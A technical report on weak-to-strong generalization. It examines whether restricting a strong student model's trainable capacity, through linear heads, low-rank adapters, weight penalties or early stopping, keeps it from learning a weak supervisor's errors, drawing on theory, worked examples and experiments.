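# Limiting a Strong Student's Capacity So That It Does Not Learn Its Supervisor's Errors

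## Why a strong student might copy its supervisor, and what it means to limit capacity

Weak-to-strong training uses labels from a weak supervisor, either a person or a less capable machine-learning model, to train a more capable model, called the strong student. Some of these weak labels are wrong, so the student can learn its supervisor's mistakes along with the task. Researchers have proposed preventing this by limiting the student's capacity, which means restricting what training can change in it, for instance by freezing most of its weights. The evidence for this approach is mixed. In theory, limiting capacity must help under certain conditions, but the first large experiments found no gain from most versions, and work from 2026 found hidden biases that pass more strongly to a restricted student.

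The question goes back to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), in which a team at OpenAI built a testable stand-in for a future problem, where people have to train AI systems whose work is too complex for people to check. A small pretrained language model took the place of the person. The team fine-tuned it (that is, trained it further) on correct labels for a task, which made it the supervisor. The supervisor then labelled examples from outside its training set, and a larger pretrained model, the student, learned from those labels. The team also trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels. That copy's performance is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the student could do with perfect supervision.

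The experiments covered 22 language datasets, chess puzzles and the human preference data behind ChatGPT. They used models from the GPT-4 family that spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute, all of which newer models have since surpassed. Students almost always beat their supervisors. On the language tasks, the largest students often closed more than half of the gap between their supervisors and the ceiling, while on the preference data students usually closed about a tenth of it.

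That distance has a standard measure, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

In a side experiment on images, the supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier with an accuracy of 56.6%. The student, a linear classifier on top of a frozen ResNet-50, reached 60.7% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 63.7% when trained on correct labels. Its PGR is therefore 4.1 / 7.1, or about 0.58. With a stronger frozen network, the student was more accurate, at 64.2%, but its PGR fell to about 0.42 because its ceiling with correct labels was 74.9%.

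A restricted student's PGR also means little unless the reader knows which restriction, if any, the ceiling model had. Burns and colleagues found that on a subset of the language tasks, with correct labels, a linear classifier on frozen features averaged 72% and full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, averaged 82%. If a supervisor scored 60% and a restricted student scored 70%, the student's PGR would be 0.83 with the linear classifier as the ceiling and 0.45 with the fully fine-tuned model.

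PGR also mixes old mistakes with new ones. Error agreement separates them: it is the share of the supervisor's wrong answers that the student repeats on unseen inputs. For a task with two possible answers, let *a* be the supervisor's accuracy, *c* the share of its right answers that the student keeps, and *e* the error agreement. Then

student accuracy = a·c + (1 − a)·(1 − e)

With a = 0.70, c = 0.95 and e = 0.70, the student's accuracy is 0.665 + 0.09, or 75.5%. This student beats its supervisor and still repeats seven in ten of its mistakes. (Some repeated mistakes are not copies, since a question can be hard for both models. The ceiling model never saw the weak labels, so its own agreement with the supervisor's errors is a reasonable baseline.)

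### Why copying is the expected failure

Training lowers a loss, which measures how far the student's predictions are from the weak labels. The loss doesn't include the correct labels, so when the supervisor is wrong about an example, the student lowers its loss by repeating the error and raises it by answering correctly. The function with the lowest possible loss is the supervisor itself. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, plain fitting should end in perfect imitation. The student's performance would then equal the supervisor's, giving a PGR of 0.

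Copying the supervisor differs from overfitting in the usual sense. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with openly available models, stresses that the PGR is measured on a separate test set, so memorising individual training examples is a different failure. A student that copies has learned to predict what the supervisor would answer on new inputs. More data usually reduces memorisation, but more weak labels can make the student better at imitating the supervisor.

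The 2023 experiments provide direct evidence of copying. On the preference data, when the student was far larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, the student often agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was correct, which can only happen if the two share mistakes. In an extreme case, the researchers added a sentence with the supervisor's verdict to every prompt, so the student only had to read it off. The average PGR dropped to 0.002, from around 0.2 on the original tasks.

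However, larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to fit them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of other, smaller models, at least on limited data. They caution that this may not hold for human errors, because future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, and may then imitate those errors easily. They add that restraining the student could therefore matter more in settings where it fits the weak labels well, which it often did not do in their experiments.

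### Random and systematic errors

How much a student copies depends on the kind of errors in the labels. Suppose 30% of the labels in a task with two possible answers are flipped at random. The inputs give no clue to which labels are wrong, and about 70% of the labels in any large group of similar inputs are still right. The student therefore minimizes its loss by giving the true answer a probability of 0.7. The errors raise the loss, but the answer with the higher probability is still the true one.

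Suppose the same number of flips fall on the longest prompts. Length then predicts the error, and the student can lower its loss by learning to reverse its answer whenever a prompt is long. An error that follows a learnable pattern in the input, as this one does, is called systematic. Burns and colleagues created both kinds of labels, matching the accuracy of a real weak model. Students trained with random flips often kept improving throughout training, while those trained with longest-prompt flips learned the error much faster than students learned the errors of a real small model.

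A cleaner version of the comparison used SciQ, a set of science questions. The researchers gave the supervisor only the first few internal features of a language model, and gave the student those features plus more from the same model. The student could therefore reproduce its supervisor exactly, and it hardly outperformed the supervisor. When they replaced the supervisor's labels with randomly corrupted ones of equal accuracy, the student was far more accurate than the labels it was trained on.

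Real supervisors, such as models or rules, give each input a fixed label, so their errors contain no outside noise to average away (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024, *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*). An error can still be hard to learn if the pattern behind it is too intricate for the student to find in its data. But some patterns are simple. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) names biases tied to demographic factors or to how the data was collected. For example, a supervisor might learn to call a scan diseased because it came from a certain hospital's machine.

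### What a limit is supposed to do

This report examines the idea that training should not teach the student an error that it cannot represent, or can represent only by losing accuracy elsewhere. Lang and colleagues state much the same condition, that the student improves on its teacher when it cannot fit the teacher's mistakes without extra error.

Their example is a crude sentiment rule that labels any text containing "incredible" positive and any text containing "horrible" negative, and leaves all other texts unlabelled. One student is a bag-of-words classifier, which adds up a separate weight for each word. It can reach zero loss by putting a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and zero on everything else. It has then copied the rule, errors included, and is useless on texts that contain neither word. The other student is a linear classifier on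 features from SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning. A scathing review that happens to contain "incredible" has features close to those of other scathing reviews, most of which have the right label. To reproduce the wrong label, the classifier would have to get many of those other reviews wrong too, which would raise its loss. This student improves on the rule, and it also does reasonably well on texts the rule never covered.

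Three restrictions recur in the literature. A linear head is a single linear layer trained on the student's frozen internal features, so training can only reweight what the pretrained model already computes. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) keeps each original weight matrix fixed and adds a trainable update to it. This update is the product of two thin matrices, and its rank is the number of independent directions in which it can act. A weight penalty either adds a term to the loss that penalizes large weights or shrinks the weights a little at every step. It is called ridge in linear regression and weight decay in neural networks. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) prove for ridge regression that the student's penalty can compensate for a teacher whose penalty is too small. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025)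 argues on theoretical grounds for early stopping, which limits the fit by ending training sooner. Burns and colleagues (2023) tried stronger weight decay, LoRA at several ranks, and training a linear head before fine-tuning the whole model. None of these improved significantly on plain fine-tuning, though they did not tune the methods fully.

### Three senses of capacity

"Capacity" can mean at least three things here, and the restrictions differ in which of them they touch.

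The simplest measure of capacity is the number of trainable parameters. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers and a rank-8 adapter about 65,000. A linear head on 4,096 features with one output has 4,096 weights and an offset. These counts are easy to compare, but they are a poor guide to which of the supervisor's errors the student will learn. In their survey *Model Complexity of Deep Learning*, Hu, Chu and colleagues (2021) consider parameter counts a measure of very limited value for deep networks, which usually have far more parameters than they need. Small models have the same problem. In the sentiment example, the bag-of-words student needs just two non-zero weights to copy the rule.

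Capacity can also mean the set of functions that the trainable parameters can express. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) calls this representational capacity. A student cannot represent an error that lies outside this set, but even a small set may contain the error. For example, if a linear formula can compute prompt length from the frozen features, a linear head can learn a mistake that depends on length.

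The last sense concerns what training finds in practice, which can be less than what the model can express. Hu and colleagues give the example of the formula ax² + bx + c, which can express any quadratic curve but produces a straight line if training sets a to 0. Arpit and colleagues define a middle notion, effective capacity, as everything a given training procedure could reach on at least one dataset. They doubt that any such measure can explain much if it ignores the actual data. Neural networks can fit pure noise, but in these experiments they learned simple patterns before memorising noise. With weak labels, this order favours the task over scattered errors early in training, but the student may also learn a mistake that follows prompt length early on, because that mistake is itself a simple pattern.

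A linear head and a low-rank adapter reduce both the number of trainable parameters and the set of functions the student can reach. A weight penalty reduces neither. The student can still express every function it could before, but larger weights now add to the training loss, so the penalty works only by changing which function training finds. It is the clearest case of a limit that leaves the student able to reproduce an error but raises the training loss for doing so.

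### The trade-off

A restriction does not distinguish between the supervisor's errors and the truth. For a linear student with squared loss and unlimited data, Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact account. Split the supervisor's error into a part that the student can represent and a part that it cannot. The student inherits the first part whole and drops the second. It also loses any part of the correct answer that it cannot represent. The improvement over the supervisor is then

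gain = (supervisor's error out of the student's reach) − (truth out of the student's reach)

with both terms measured as mean squares. A tighter limit can raise the first term, and it can raise the second as well. The supervisor's accuracy does not settle the balance. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, and the student's error comes out at 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending only on whether the large component of the error falls outside what the student can represent. The formula is exact for linear students of this kind; nonlinear fine-tuning falls outside it.

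The amount of training data can also limit a student's capacity. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a linear student of the same type and size as its teacher, trained with no penalty and no early stopping. The student is trained on *m* weak labels, fewer than its number of weights, so it can move only within an *m*-dimensional part of the space of possible weights and cannot reproduce its teacher exactly. It misses much of the signal if *m* is too small and generally learns the teacher's noise if *m* is too large. It beats the teacher only in an intermediate range, which splits into two separate intervals of *m* for some noise levels and data distributions.

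## Checking which errors a limited student cannot copy

By Li and Cai's formula, a limit helps only if it puts more of the supervisor's error than of the truth out of the student's reach. So it is worth finding out where the errors lie before deciding how tight to make the limit.

### The projection result

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a guarantee for tasks with numerical answers, such as predicting how soluble a molecule is. Their student trains a simple function, usually a linear head, on frozen features. It can only learn functions of this form, and training picks the one closest to the weak labels.

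Write D(f, g) for the average of (f(x) − g(x))² over all inputs x. Let *t* be the truth, *w* the supervisor's function and *s* the student's. The supervisor's error is then D(w, t) and the student's error is D(s, t). The remaining distance between the trained student and the weak labels, D(s, w), is the misfit. If the student's set is convex and contains the truth, then

D(s, t) ≤ D(w, t) − D(s, w)

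The student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the misfit. A set of functions is convex if every mixture of two members is also a member. Linear heads on the same features form a convex set, because averaging the weights of two heads gives another head whose output is the average of theirs.

The proof starts by splitting the step from supervisor to truth into two steps that meet at the student:

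D(w, t) = D(s, w) + D(s, t) + 2 · average of (t − s)(s − w)

The inequality follows if the last term is not negative. To see that it isn't, move the student a small fraction λ of the way towards the truth, to s + λ(t − s). This is a mixture of the student and the truth, so by convexity it is still in the set. Since *s* was already the closest member to the weak labels, the move cannot bring the student closer to them:

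D(s, w) + 2λ · average of (t − s)(s − w) + λ² D(s, t) ≥ D(s, w)

Subtracting D(s, w) from both sides, dividing by λ and letting λ shrink to zero shows that the average of (t − s)(s − w) is at least zero, which completes the proof. Geometrically, the lines from the student to the supervisor and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By the inequality version of Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is therefore at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each of them.

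A student with a linear head and no penalty on its weights can move away from the truth as freely as towards it. The same argument shows that the average cannot be positive either, so it is zero and the gain equals the misfit, which agrees with Li and Cai's formula. When the student can represent the truth fully, the misfit is the part of the supervisor's error that the student cannot represent.

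Charikar and colleagues checked the result on artificial tasks. They generated the correct answers from the features of a random five-layer network. The supervisor had a linear head on features from a two-layer network, and the student had one on features from an eight-layer network. Over 100 tasks, with 2,000 weakly labelled examples each, the gain was close to the misfit, even where the student's features only approximated the true ones.

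### An example with three inputs

Suppose there are only three inputs, so a function is a list of three answers. Squared error here is the sum of the squared differences, not their average. The truth is (1, 1, 0) and the supervisor answers (1.6, 1, 0.8), so the supervisor's squared error is 0.6² + 0.8² = 1.00.

One possible limit forces the student to answer 0 on the third input, which confines it to the plane of the first two coordinates. The point in that plane closest to the supervisor is (1.6, 1, 0). The student drops the error on the third input (0.64) and copies the error on the first (0.36).

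A tighter limit also forces the student to give the same answer to the first two inputs, so it can now produce only points on the line through the origin and (1, 1, 0). The closest point on that line is (1.3, 1.3, 0), with an error of 0.18. The student spreads the supervisor's error on the first input over two inputs, which halves its squared size.

Another line, the first axis, restricts the student just as much. The student must answer 0 on both the second and third inputs, so its answers are (1.6, 0, 0). The limit again prevents it from copying the supervisor's error on the third input, but also prevents it from giving the correct answer on the second. The student's error is 1.36, worse than the supervisor's.

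| What the student can reach | Where it lands | Squared error | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | (1.6, 1, 0.8) | 1.00 | 0 |
| Plane through the origin, the truth and the supervisor | (1.6, 1, 0.8) | 1.00 | 0 |
| Plane of the first two coordinates | (1.6, 1, 0) | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Line through (1, 1, 0) | (1.3, 1.3, 0) | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| First axis | (1.6, 0, 0) | 1.36 | 1.64 |

The direction of a limit matters as well as its size, and a count of trainable parameters measures only the size. Both planes in the table have two dimensions and contain the truth, but a student confined to one copies the whole error, while a student confined to the other copies about a third of it. The two lines have one dimension each and give the best and the worst student in the table.

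The table also shows why a large misfit does not by itself indicate a good student. The worst student has the largest misfit, 1.64, of which 0.64 is supervisor error it avoided and 1.00 is truth it failed to learn. Someone with only the weak labels could not separate these two parts.

### When the assumptions fail

Along the first axis, the truth no longer lies in the student's set, so the simple inequality fails. Charikar and colleagues prove a weaker version for students that can nearly represent the truth. If the best function in the set has an average squared error of ε, the bound on the student's error rises by an amount of order √ε, which can be much larger than ε. For example, when ε is 0.01, √ε is 0.1. The guarantee therefore weakens quickly once the capacity limit starts to keep the student from representing the truth exactly.

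The assumption fails badly in one of their experiments, where they swapped the two networks so that the supervisor had the better features. The weak labels were then nearly correct, and the misfit matched the student's loss of accuracy instead of its gain. The same reversal happened without a swap when they gave both networks too little pretraining data, and the eight-layer network learned worse features than the two-layer one. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the student has better features than its supervisor, which a larger student does not always have.

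Convexity also matters, because without it the student may be unable to move towards the truth in small steps. In an extreme case with the same three inputs, the student can give only two sets of answers, the truth or (1.9, 1, 1.2). Training selects the second because its squared distance from the supervisor's answers is 0.25, compared with 1.00 for the truth. But its squared distance from the truth is 2.25, more than twice the supervisor's error. Full fine-tuning generally gives a non-convex set, and so do low-rank adapters, since the average of two rank-8 updates can have rank 16.

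Real non-convex sets may cause less trouble than this. Charikar and colleagues repeated their artificial tasks with a nonlinear function applied after the linear head, which makes the set non-convex, and the gain still tracked the misfit for all three functions they tried. But this is a small departure from a linear head, so it is weak evidence about changing every layer of a language model.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) drops both convexity and the requirement that the truth lie in the set. Its inequality has the same form, except that every term is an average over many possible training runs of both models, and there is an extra residual. For squared loss, the residual is twice the product of two typical distances, one from the student to the truth and one from the student to the average prediction of all the supervisors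 whose labels could have produced that student. The residual vanishes if the student's predictions match that average, which happens in the paper's ridge regression example as the student grows larger.

This theorem is broader but offers less protection against systematic errors. Averaging removes whatever varies between supervisors and keeps any mistake they all share. With a single fixed supervisor, the average is that supervisor, and the inequality reduces to the triangle inequality, which holds for every student, including one that does worse than its supervisor.

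The original result also requires squared loss, but most experiments in the field use classification, usually with cross-entropy loss. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to Bregman divergences, a family of measures of difference that includes both losses. The extension either still requires the set to be convex or lets the student be a mixture of *k* strong models, with an additional error that shrinks as *k* grows. Xu and colleagues point out that the set is usually not convex in classification, because of the step that turns a model's scores into probabilities.

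These divergences also depend on the order of comparison. The misfit in Mulgund and Pabbaraju's inequality runs from the student to the supervisor, while standard cross-entropy training minimises the divergence in the opposite order. Xu and colleagues prove a counterpart for the standard order, but it also reverses the order for each model's distance from the truth. Even where such a bound applies, it concerns probabilities, so a student can have a lower cross-entropy than its supervisor and still give as many wrong answers.

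Finally, the simple inequality assumes that the student finds the function closest to its supervisor's over all possible inputs, but a real student sees only a finite sample. The resulting error term in Charikar and colleagues' bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of weak labels, so halving it takes sixteen times as many labels. Their tests on real molecules show that such terms are not negligible. The student was a linear head on MolBERT, a language model pretrained on molecules, and the supervisors used much smaller networks. On Lipop, a dataset about how readily molecules dissolve in fats, the student's error exceeded the inequality's limit, the supervisor's error minus the misfit, for all eight supervisors. With the best supervisor, the limit was 0.90 and the student's error was 1.07. On a solubility dataset, the limit was negative for four of the eight supervisors, although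 a squared error cannot be negative.

The bound was still useful for ranking supervisors. On both of these datasets, the supervisor with the lowest bound produced the best student, but this did not hold on a third dataset. Computing the bound requires some correct labels, because it depends on the supervisor's true error.

### Errors built to be easy or hard to copy

The theorems describe a student that finds the best fit. Burns and colleagues tested what training does in practice, using weak labels whose error structure they knew in advance.

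In the SciQ experiment, where the student had all of its supervisor's features and more, both models were linear classifiers. The student could copy its supervisor, including every systematic error, by giving zero weight to the extra features. A linear head severely restricts training, but here it blocked almost none of the supervisor's errors. On test questions, the students agreed with their supervisors much more often than the supervisors were right. They did not always agree, which the researchers attributed to finite data and a light weight penalty.

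The same students largely overcame random label flips, which no function of the features can predict. The researchers then combined the two kinds of error by randomly flipping some labels from a supervisor that used 300 features. A student with all the features recovered to roughly the accuracy this supervisor had before the flips, removing the noise but keeping the supervisor's bias.

A mixture like this can make PGR misleading. Suppose a supervisor is right 80% of the time and random flips then change 10% of its labels, which leaves 74% of them correct. If the student reaches 80% and the ceiling is 90%, its PGR measured from the noisy labels is 6/16, or about 0.38. A student could get this fairly good score while repeating every one of the supervisor's systematic errors.

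On the ordinary language tasks, Burns and colleagues compared six equally accurate sets of labels. One came from a real weak model. For the others, they flipped labels at random, on the longest prompts, on the shortest prompts, on the examples where the ceiling model was least confident, and on those where it was most confidently correct. The students' results varied widely from set to set. With random flips, students often kept improving throughout training, so an experiment that corrupts labels at random can make almost any training method look safe. The researchers call random noise a trivial choice, very unlike the human errors they ultimately care about.

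The researchers also tried a confidence loss, an extra training term that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions even when they contradict the labels. It reached a PGR of about 0.8 on the original tasks. In the test where every prompt contained the supervisor's verdict, plain fine-tuning gained almost nothing, and the confidence loss averaged a PGR of only 0.046, with large differences between tasks. Although the confidence loss is not a capacity limit, the test matters for limits too, because the frozen features probably record the verdict in the prompt, and a linear head can extract it if they do.

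### The overlap between two sets of features

In these artificial cases the researchers knew which errors the student could express. In *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025) give a way to estimate which errors a real student can express from the features of the student and its supervisor. They study linear heads on frozen features, trained with squared loss and a weight penalty.

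The analysis starts from the idea that only some directions in a model's features affect its answers on new inputs. In these directions, called principal, the training sample reliably represents the whole population. The features also tend to vary most in these directions. Variation in the other directions is small and evenly spread, and a model can use it to memorise training examples, but it has almost no effect on the model's answers on new ones.

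Let *y* be the list of correct answers on the student's *n* training inputs. A matrix P_w keeps the part of such a list that the supervisor's principal features can express, and P_s does the same for the student. Both also shrink what they keep, to account for the weight penalty. The part of the truth that the supervisor misses is then (I − P_w)y, where I is the matrix that leaves a list unchanged. Applying P_s to this keeps what the student can express. For large samples, the main theorem states that

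gap to the ceiling ≈ (1/n) · ‖P_s (I − P_w) y‖²

Here the gap is the mean squared difference between the predictions of the student and those of a ceiling model that is also limited to a linear head on the same frozen features. So the student copies the errors in the overlap between what the supervisor's features miss and what the student's features cover.

A toy case from the paper shows the mechanism. The correct answer *y* is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The supervisor's one useful feature mixes *y* with an unrelated random number *z*, in a ratio that makes its best prediction 0.6*y* + 0.49*z*. Its error is −0.4*y* + 0.49*z*, with a mean square of 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40. The student has a feature equal to *y* and a very large number of noise features. It copies the −0.4*y* part of the error, which it can express, and so underestimates every answer by 40%. The *z* part disappears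 on new inputs because the student cannot express it there, which leaves a mean squared error of 0.16.

On the training data, however, the student fits the weak labels almost perfectly, because it uses the noise features to memorise the value of *z* for each example. Researchers call this benign overfitting. It qualifies the idea, also found in Lang and colleagues' theory, that a student must fail to fit the wrong labels to correct them. It also means that the misfit has to be measured on unseen inputs. In the toy case, the misfit is close to 0 on the training data and 0.24 on new inputs, and only the second number equals the gain over the supervisor.

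The correct answers *y* appear in the formula, but Xue and colleagues derive a measure that does without them. They take the largest factor by which P_s(I − P_w) can stretch any list of answers, which gives the worst case over all possible tasks on those inputs. They then tested whether this number predicts the student's error in three settings:

- 150 small transformers supervised a linear head on MolBERT in molecular prediction.
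- 22 models that turn text into lists of numbers supervised a linear head on a stronger model of the same type, NV-Embed-v2, on two datasets of moral judgments.
- 28 smaller language models supervised Qwen-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, on science questions, product reviews and reading comprehension. Here the researchers fine-tuned the whole student.

The overlap correlated strongly with the student's error in all three settings, even though the theory does not cover the third. The correlation also held among the smaller supervisors in the third setting, where the size of a supervisor's internal features predicted the student's error poorly. But to compute the overlap, the researchers had to choose which directions to count as principal and how much shrinkage to assume, separately for the student and the supervisors.

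Using the overlap to choose a limit has two problems. First, the experiments kept the student fixed and varied the supervisor in every setting, so they show that the overlap can rank supervisors, but not that it can rank limits on one student. Second, a tighter limit shrinks P_s, so the overlap can fall to zero even if the student has learned nothing. The formula measures the distance to a ceiling with the same limit, so it does not register a drop in the ceiling itself.

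The theory also assumes that the supervisor learned from correct answers and makes errors only because its features cannot express them. The formula therefore does not cover errors that a supervisor had the knowledge to avoid, such as those that biased training data or a person's prejudice may cause.

### Why the students of 2023 copied less than they could have

Early stopping does not explain why larger students repeated fewer of their supervisors' errors, because Burns and colleagues did not use it in that comparison. The trend also held when they measured cross-entropy instead of counting answers. They point to similar results in distillation, where students trained on a teacher model's outputs often fail to match the teacher closely, even when they are large enough to do so.

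This is one reason why a capacity limit had few errors to remove in the first large experiments. If a fully trainable student already has trouble fitting the supervisor's errors, preventing it from fitting them changes less. Still, stopping training when accuracy on the correct labels was highest raised PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks and about 5 on the preference data, which shows that students did learn some harmful errors late in training. Real applications lack the correct labels needed to choose this stopping point.

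Their caution about human errors makes sense because models trained on human writing have reason to learn what people believe, including what they wrongly believe. The students of 2023 had no particular reason to have features that predict a small language model's errors. Burns and colleagues add that their experiments may therefore overstate how well students generalise. They conjecture that if two students are equally capable at the task, the one that better imitates its supervisor will generalise worse.

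In the terms of the projection result, a feature that predicts a person's answer lets a linear head reproduce that person's errors. The SciQ experiment is then a closer model of the situation than the experiments with real weak supervisors. Freezing the features gives no protection, because pretraining has already put the error into them.

### A short diagnostic procedure

The following check combines these results. It needs a small set of trusted labels, which are more reliable than the supervisor's, for inputs that are not in the student's weakly labeled training data.

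1. Mark the trusted examples that the supervisor gets wrong and look for patterns, such as length, topic or source. Then train the limited student on half of the trusted set to predict where the supervisor errs, and test it on the other half. If it succeeds, the errors have a pattern that this student can find. Failure is weak evidence, because the real student will see many more weak labels and may find a pattern that a hundred trusted examples do not reveal.
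2. Train the limited student on the weak labels and measure its error agreement on the trusted set. For comparison, do the same with a fully fine-tuned student and with the limited student trained on correct labels, if there are enough of them. If the limit has not lowered the error agreement, the errors are probably still within reach. The count is often small. With 200 trusted labels and a supervisor that is right 80% of the time, there are about 40 errors, and an error agreement of 0.7 has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.
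3. Measure the misfit on unseen inputs and use the trusted labels to divide it up. Where the student departs from the supervisor, count how often it corrects a mistake and how often it spoils a right answer. If it spoils as many as it corrects, the limit has removed as much truth as error.
4. Repeat the check with a different kind of limit before tightening the first one. If the error lies in a direction that the first limit leaves open, as in the plane that contained both the truth and the supervisor, a smaller number of trainable parameters may not keep it out.

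## Training only a linear head

Training only a linear head is the easiest of the three restrictions to try and the closest to the setting of the previous section's theorems. Burns and colleagues argue that if a strong model already understands a task, bringing out that knowledge should not require changing the model much. They add that if a linear head could roughly recover the best solution, researchers could search only among linear heads, a far smaller set than all the models that fine-tuning can produce.

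### The procedure

For a task with two possible answers, yes and no, the procedure has three steps:

1. Run every weakly labelled input through the frozen student and save the activations, which are the numbers that a chosen layer outputs. A language model produces a separate list of activations for each token (a word or piece of a word). A common choice is the list for the last token, because only there has the model processed the whole prompt.
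2. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the weak labels from these activations.
3. For a new input, run the frozen student again, take the activations at the same place and apply the fitted head.

Let h_i be the list of *d* activations for input *i*, and q_i the probability of "yes" according to the supervisor. The head has a list of weights *w* and an offset *b*, and its own probability of "yes" is

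p_i = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h_i + b)))

Training chooses *w* and *b* to minimise

−(1/n) Σ [q_i log p_i + (1 − q_i) log(1 − p_i)] + (λ/2) ‖w‖²

The loss is the cross-entropy between the head's predictions and the *n* weak labels, plus an L2 penalty equal to the sum of the squared weights multiplied by a strength λ/2. It has no local minima besides the global one, so if training runs to convergence, the result doesn't depend on the starting weights or the order of the examples, whereas in full fine-tuning it can.

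The user has to choose the layer, the penalty and the number of examples. The layer determines which features the head can use, and so which truths and errors it can learn. To measure how linearly a model represents a task, Burns and colleagues used only the final activations, from which the model predicts words. EleutherAI used a layer halfway through the network. A larger penalty λ keeps the weights small, which makes the head rely more on the directions in which the activations vary most. The number of examples matters relative to *d*, because a head with more features than examples can memorise its labels.

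Making these choices by how well each setting predicts held-out weak labels favours the setting that best imitates the supervisor, including its errors. Yet this is the obvious method when there are no trusted labels.

### Which errors a head copies

At the minimum of the loss, its slope with respect to each weight is zero. Working this out gives

(1/n) Σ (q_i − p_i) h_i = λ w

Suppose one of the features is 1 for long prompts and 0 for all others. Without a penalty, the right-hand side is zero, so the head's probabilities add up to the same total as the supervisor's over the long training prompts. If the correct answer is "yes" for half of these prompts and the supervisor gives "yes" an average probability of 70%, the head's average is also 70%. The same holds if a weighted sum of several features is 1 for long prompts and 0 for all others.

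Only a strong penalty weakens this match much. When λ = 0.01, the length feature has a weight of 1 and a quarter of the prompts are long, the head's average falls from 70% to 66%. A much stronger penalty would reduce the bias further, but it would also shrink the weights that carry the correct answer.

However, not every error that depends on length is a linear function of the features. Imagine a student whose features record only the correct answer (+1 for yes, −1 for no) and the length of the prompt (1 if long, 0 if short). Half of the correct answers are "yes", and 30% of the prompts are long. Consider two supervisors that both answer every short prompt correctly:

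- **Always yes.** The supervisor answers "yes" to every long prompt, so it is right 85% of the time. The head can copy it exactly with a weight of 1 on the correct answer and 2 on length, which makes the score positive for every long prompt. The student is also right 85% of the time.
- **Always reversed.** The supervisor gives the wrong answer to every long prompt, so it is right 70% of the time. To copy it, the head would need a feature that multiplies the correct answer by length. Without one, the loss is lowest when the head gives the correct answer a probability of 0.7 on every prompt, so the student is right every time.

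The less accurate supervisor produces the better student because its error requires a combination of features that the student hasn't already computed. Full fine-tuning could teach the layers to compute that combination, so freezing them protects the student here. But pretrained models compute many such combinations, and if the product of answer and length is among the frozen features, the head copies the less accurate supervisor too.

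### A head can still memorise

Freezing the layers doesn't by itself prevent memorisation. Suppose the student has 4,096 features and there are 3,000 weakly labelled examples. Asking the head to output a given number for each example sets up 3,000 linear equations in 4,096 unknown weights. Unless the activations for one example are a weighted sum of those for others, these equations have infinitely many solutions for any labels at all, including labels from coin flips. The solution with the smallest weights is

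w = Xᵀ (X Xᵀ)⁻¹ y

where *X* has one row of activations per example and *y* is the list of labels.

With yes-or-no labels, the head only needs to put each example on the right side of a boundary, so it can memorise even more. By a theorem Thomas Cover proved in 1965, a head with 4,096 weights can fit half of all possible labellings of 8,192 examples, provided the examples have no special alignment. With 10,000 examples, the share is practically zero. A head on a modern language model can therefore easily memorise a few thousand weak labels, which is a realistic number for many tasks.

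A student can memorise wrong labels without repeating all of the errors on new inputs, as in the toy case from the previous section. Wu and Sahai (2025) prove a more extreme result in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*. Their student is a linear model that fits every weak label exactly, using the formula above. Its features include all of the supervisor's, so it could also reproduce the supervisor perfectly. The supervisor's training set is so small that its labels are barely better than guesses. The student's accuracy still approaches 100% when there are enough weak labels, but with too few it is no better than guessing.

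This works because the student's features vary far more in the direction that determines the answer than in most others. The weak labels contain a slight but consistent signal in that direction, and it accumulates as examples are added. The errors are spread thinly over a huge number of others. The proof assumes that the features are normally distributed, that the correct answer depends on one of the strongly varying directions, and that the number of features grows faster than the number of examples.

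The SciQ student also had all of its supervisor's features and more, yet it hardly improved on its supervisor. The results probably differ because the supervisors' errors had different causes. Wu and Sahai's supervisor fails because it has too few examples for its many features, which makes its errors look like noise to the student. The SciQ supervisors had 10,000 training examples but lacked some useful features, so their errors probably followed a stable pattern in the features they did have.

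### Weak-to-strong experiments with heads

Burns and colleagues repeated part of their language experiments, training only linear heads. They froze every supervisor and student from the GPT-4 family and trained a new linear head on each for up to 200 passes through the data, without weight decay. They stopped training early based on agreement with held-out weak labels. The ceiling models were also linear heads on frozen features.

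The trends resembled those from fine-tuning, although fine-tuning gave better results. Weak-to-strong generalisation therefore doesn't depend on retraining the student's layers. But the experiment is weak evidence that training only a head prevents the student from learning its supervisor's errors. The supervisors were also trained this way, so the students learned from different weak labels than in the fine-tuning experiments. The results are also test accuracies, which don't distinguish errors copied from the supervisor from new ones.

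The researchers valued linear heads mainly as a fast way to test ideas, since training them takes much less time than fine-tuning. The confidence loss and bootstrapping both first looked promising with heads. Bootstrapping trains a chain of increasingly large students that each label data for the next. With fine-tuning, the confidence loss worked well on the language tasks when the student was much larger than its supervisor, but bootstrapping brought only small improvements on those tasks.

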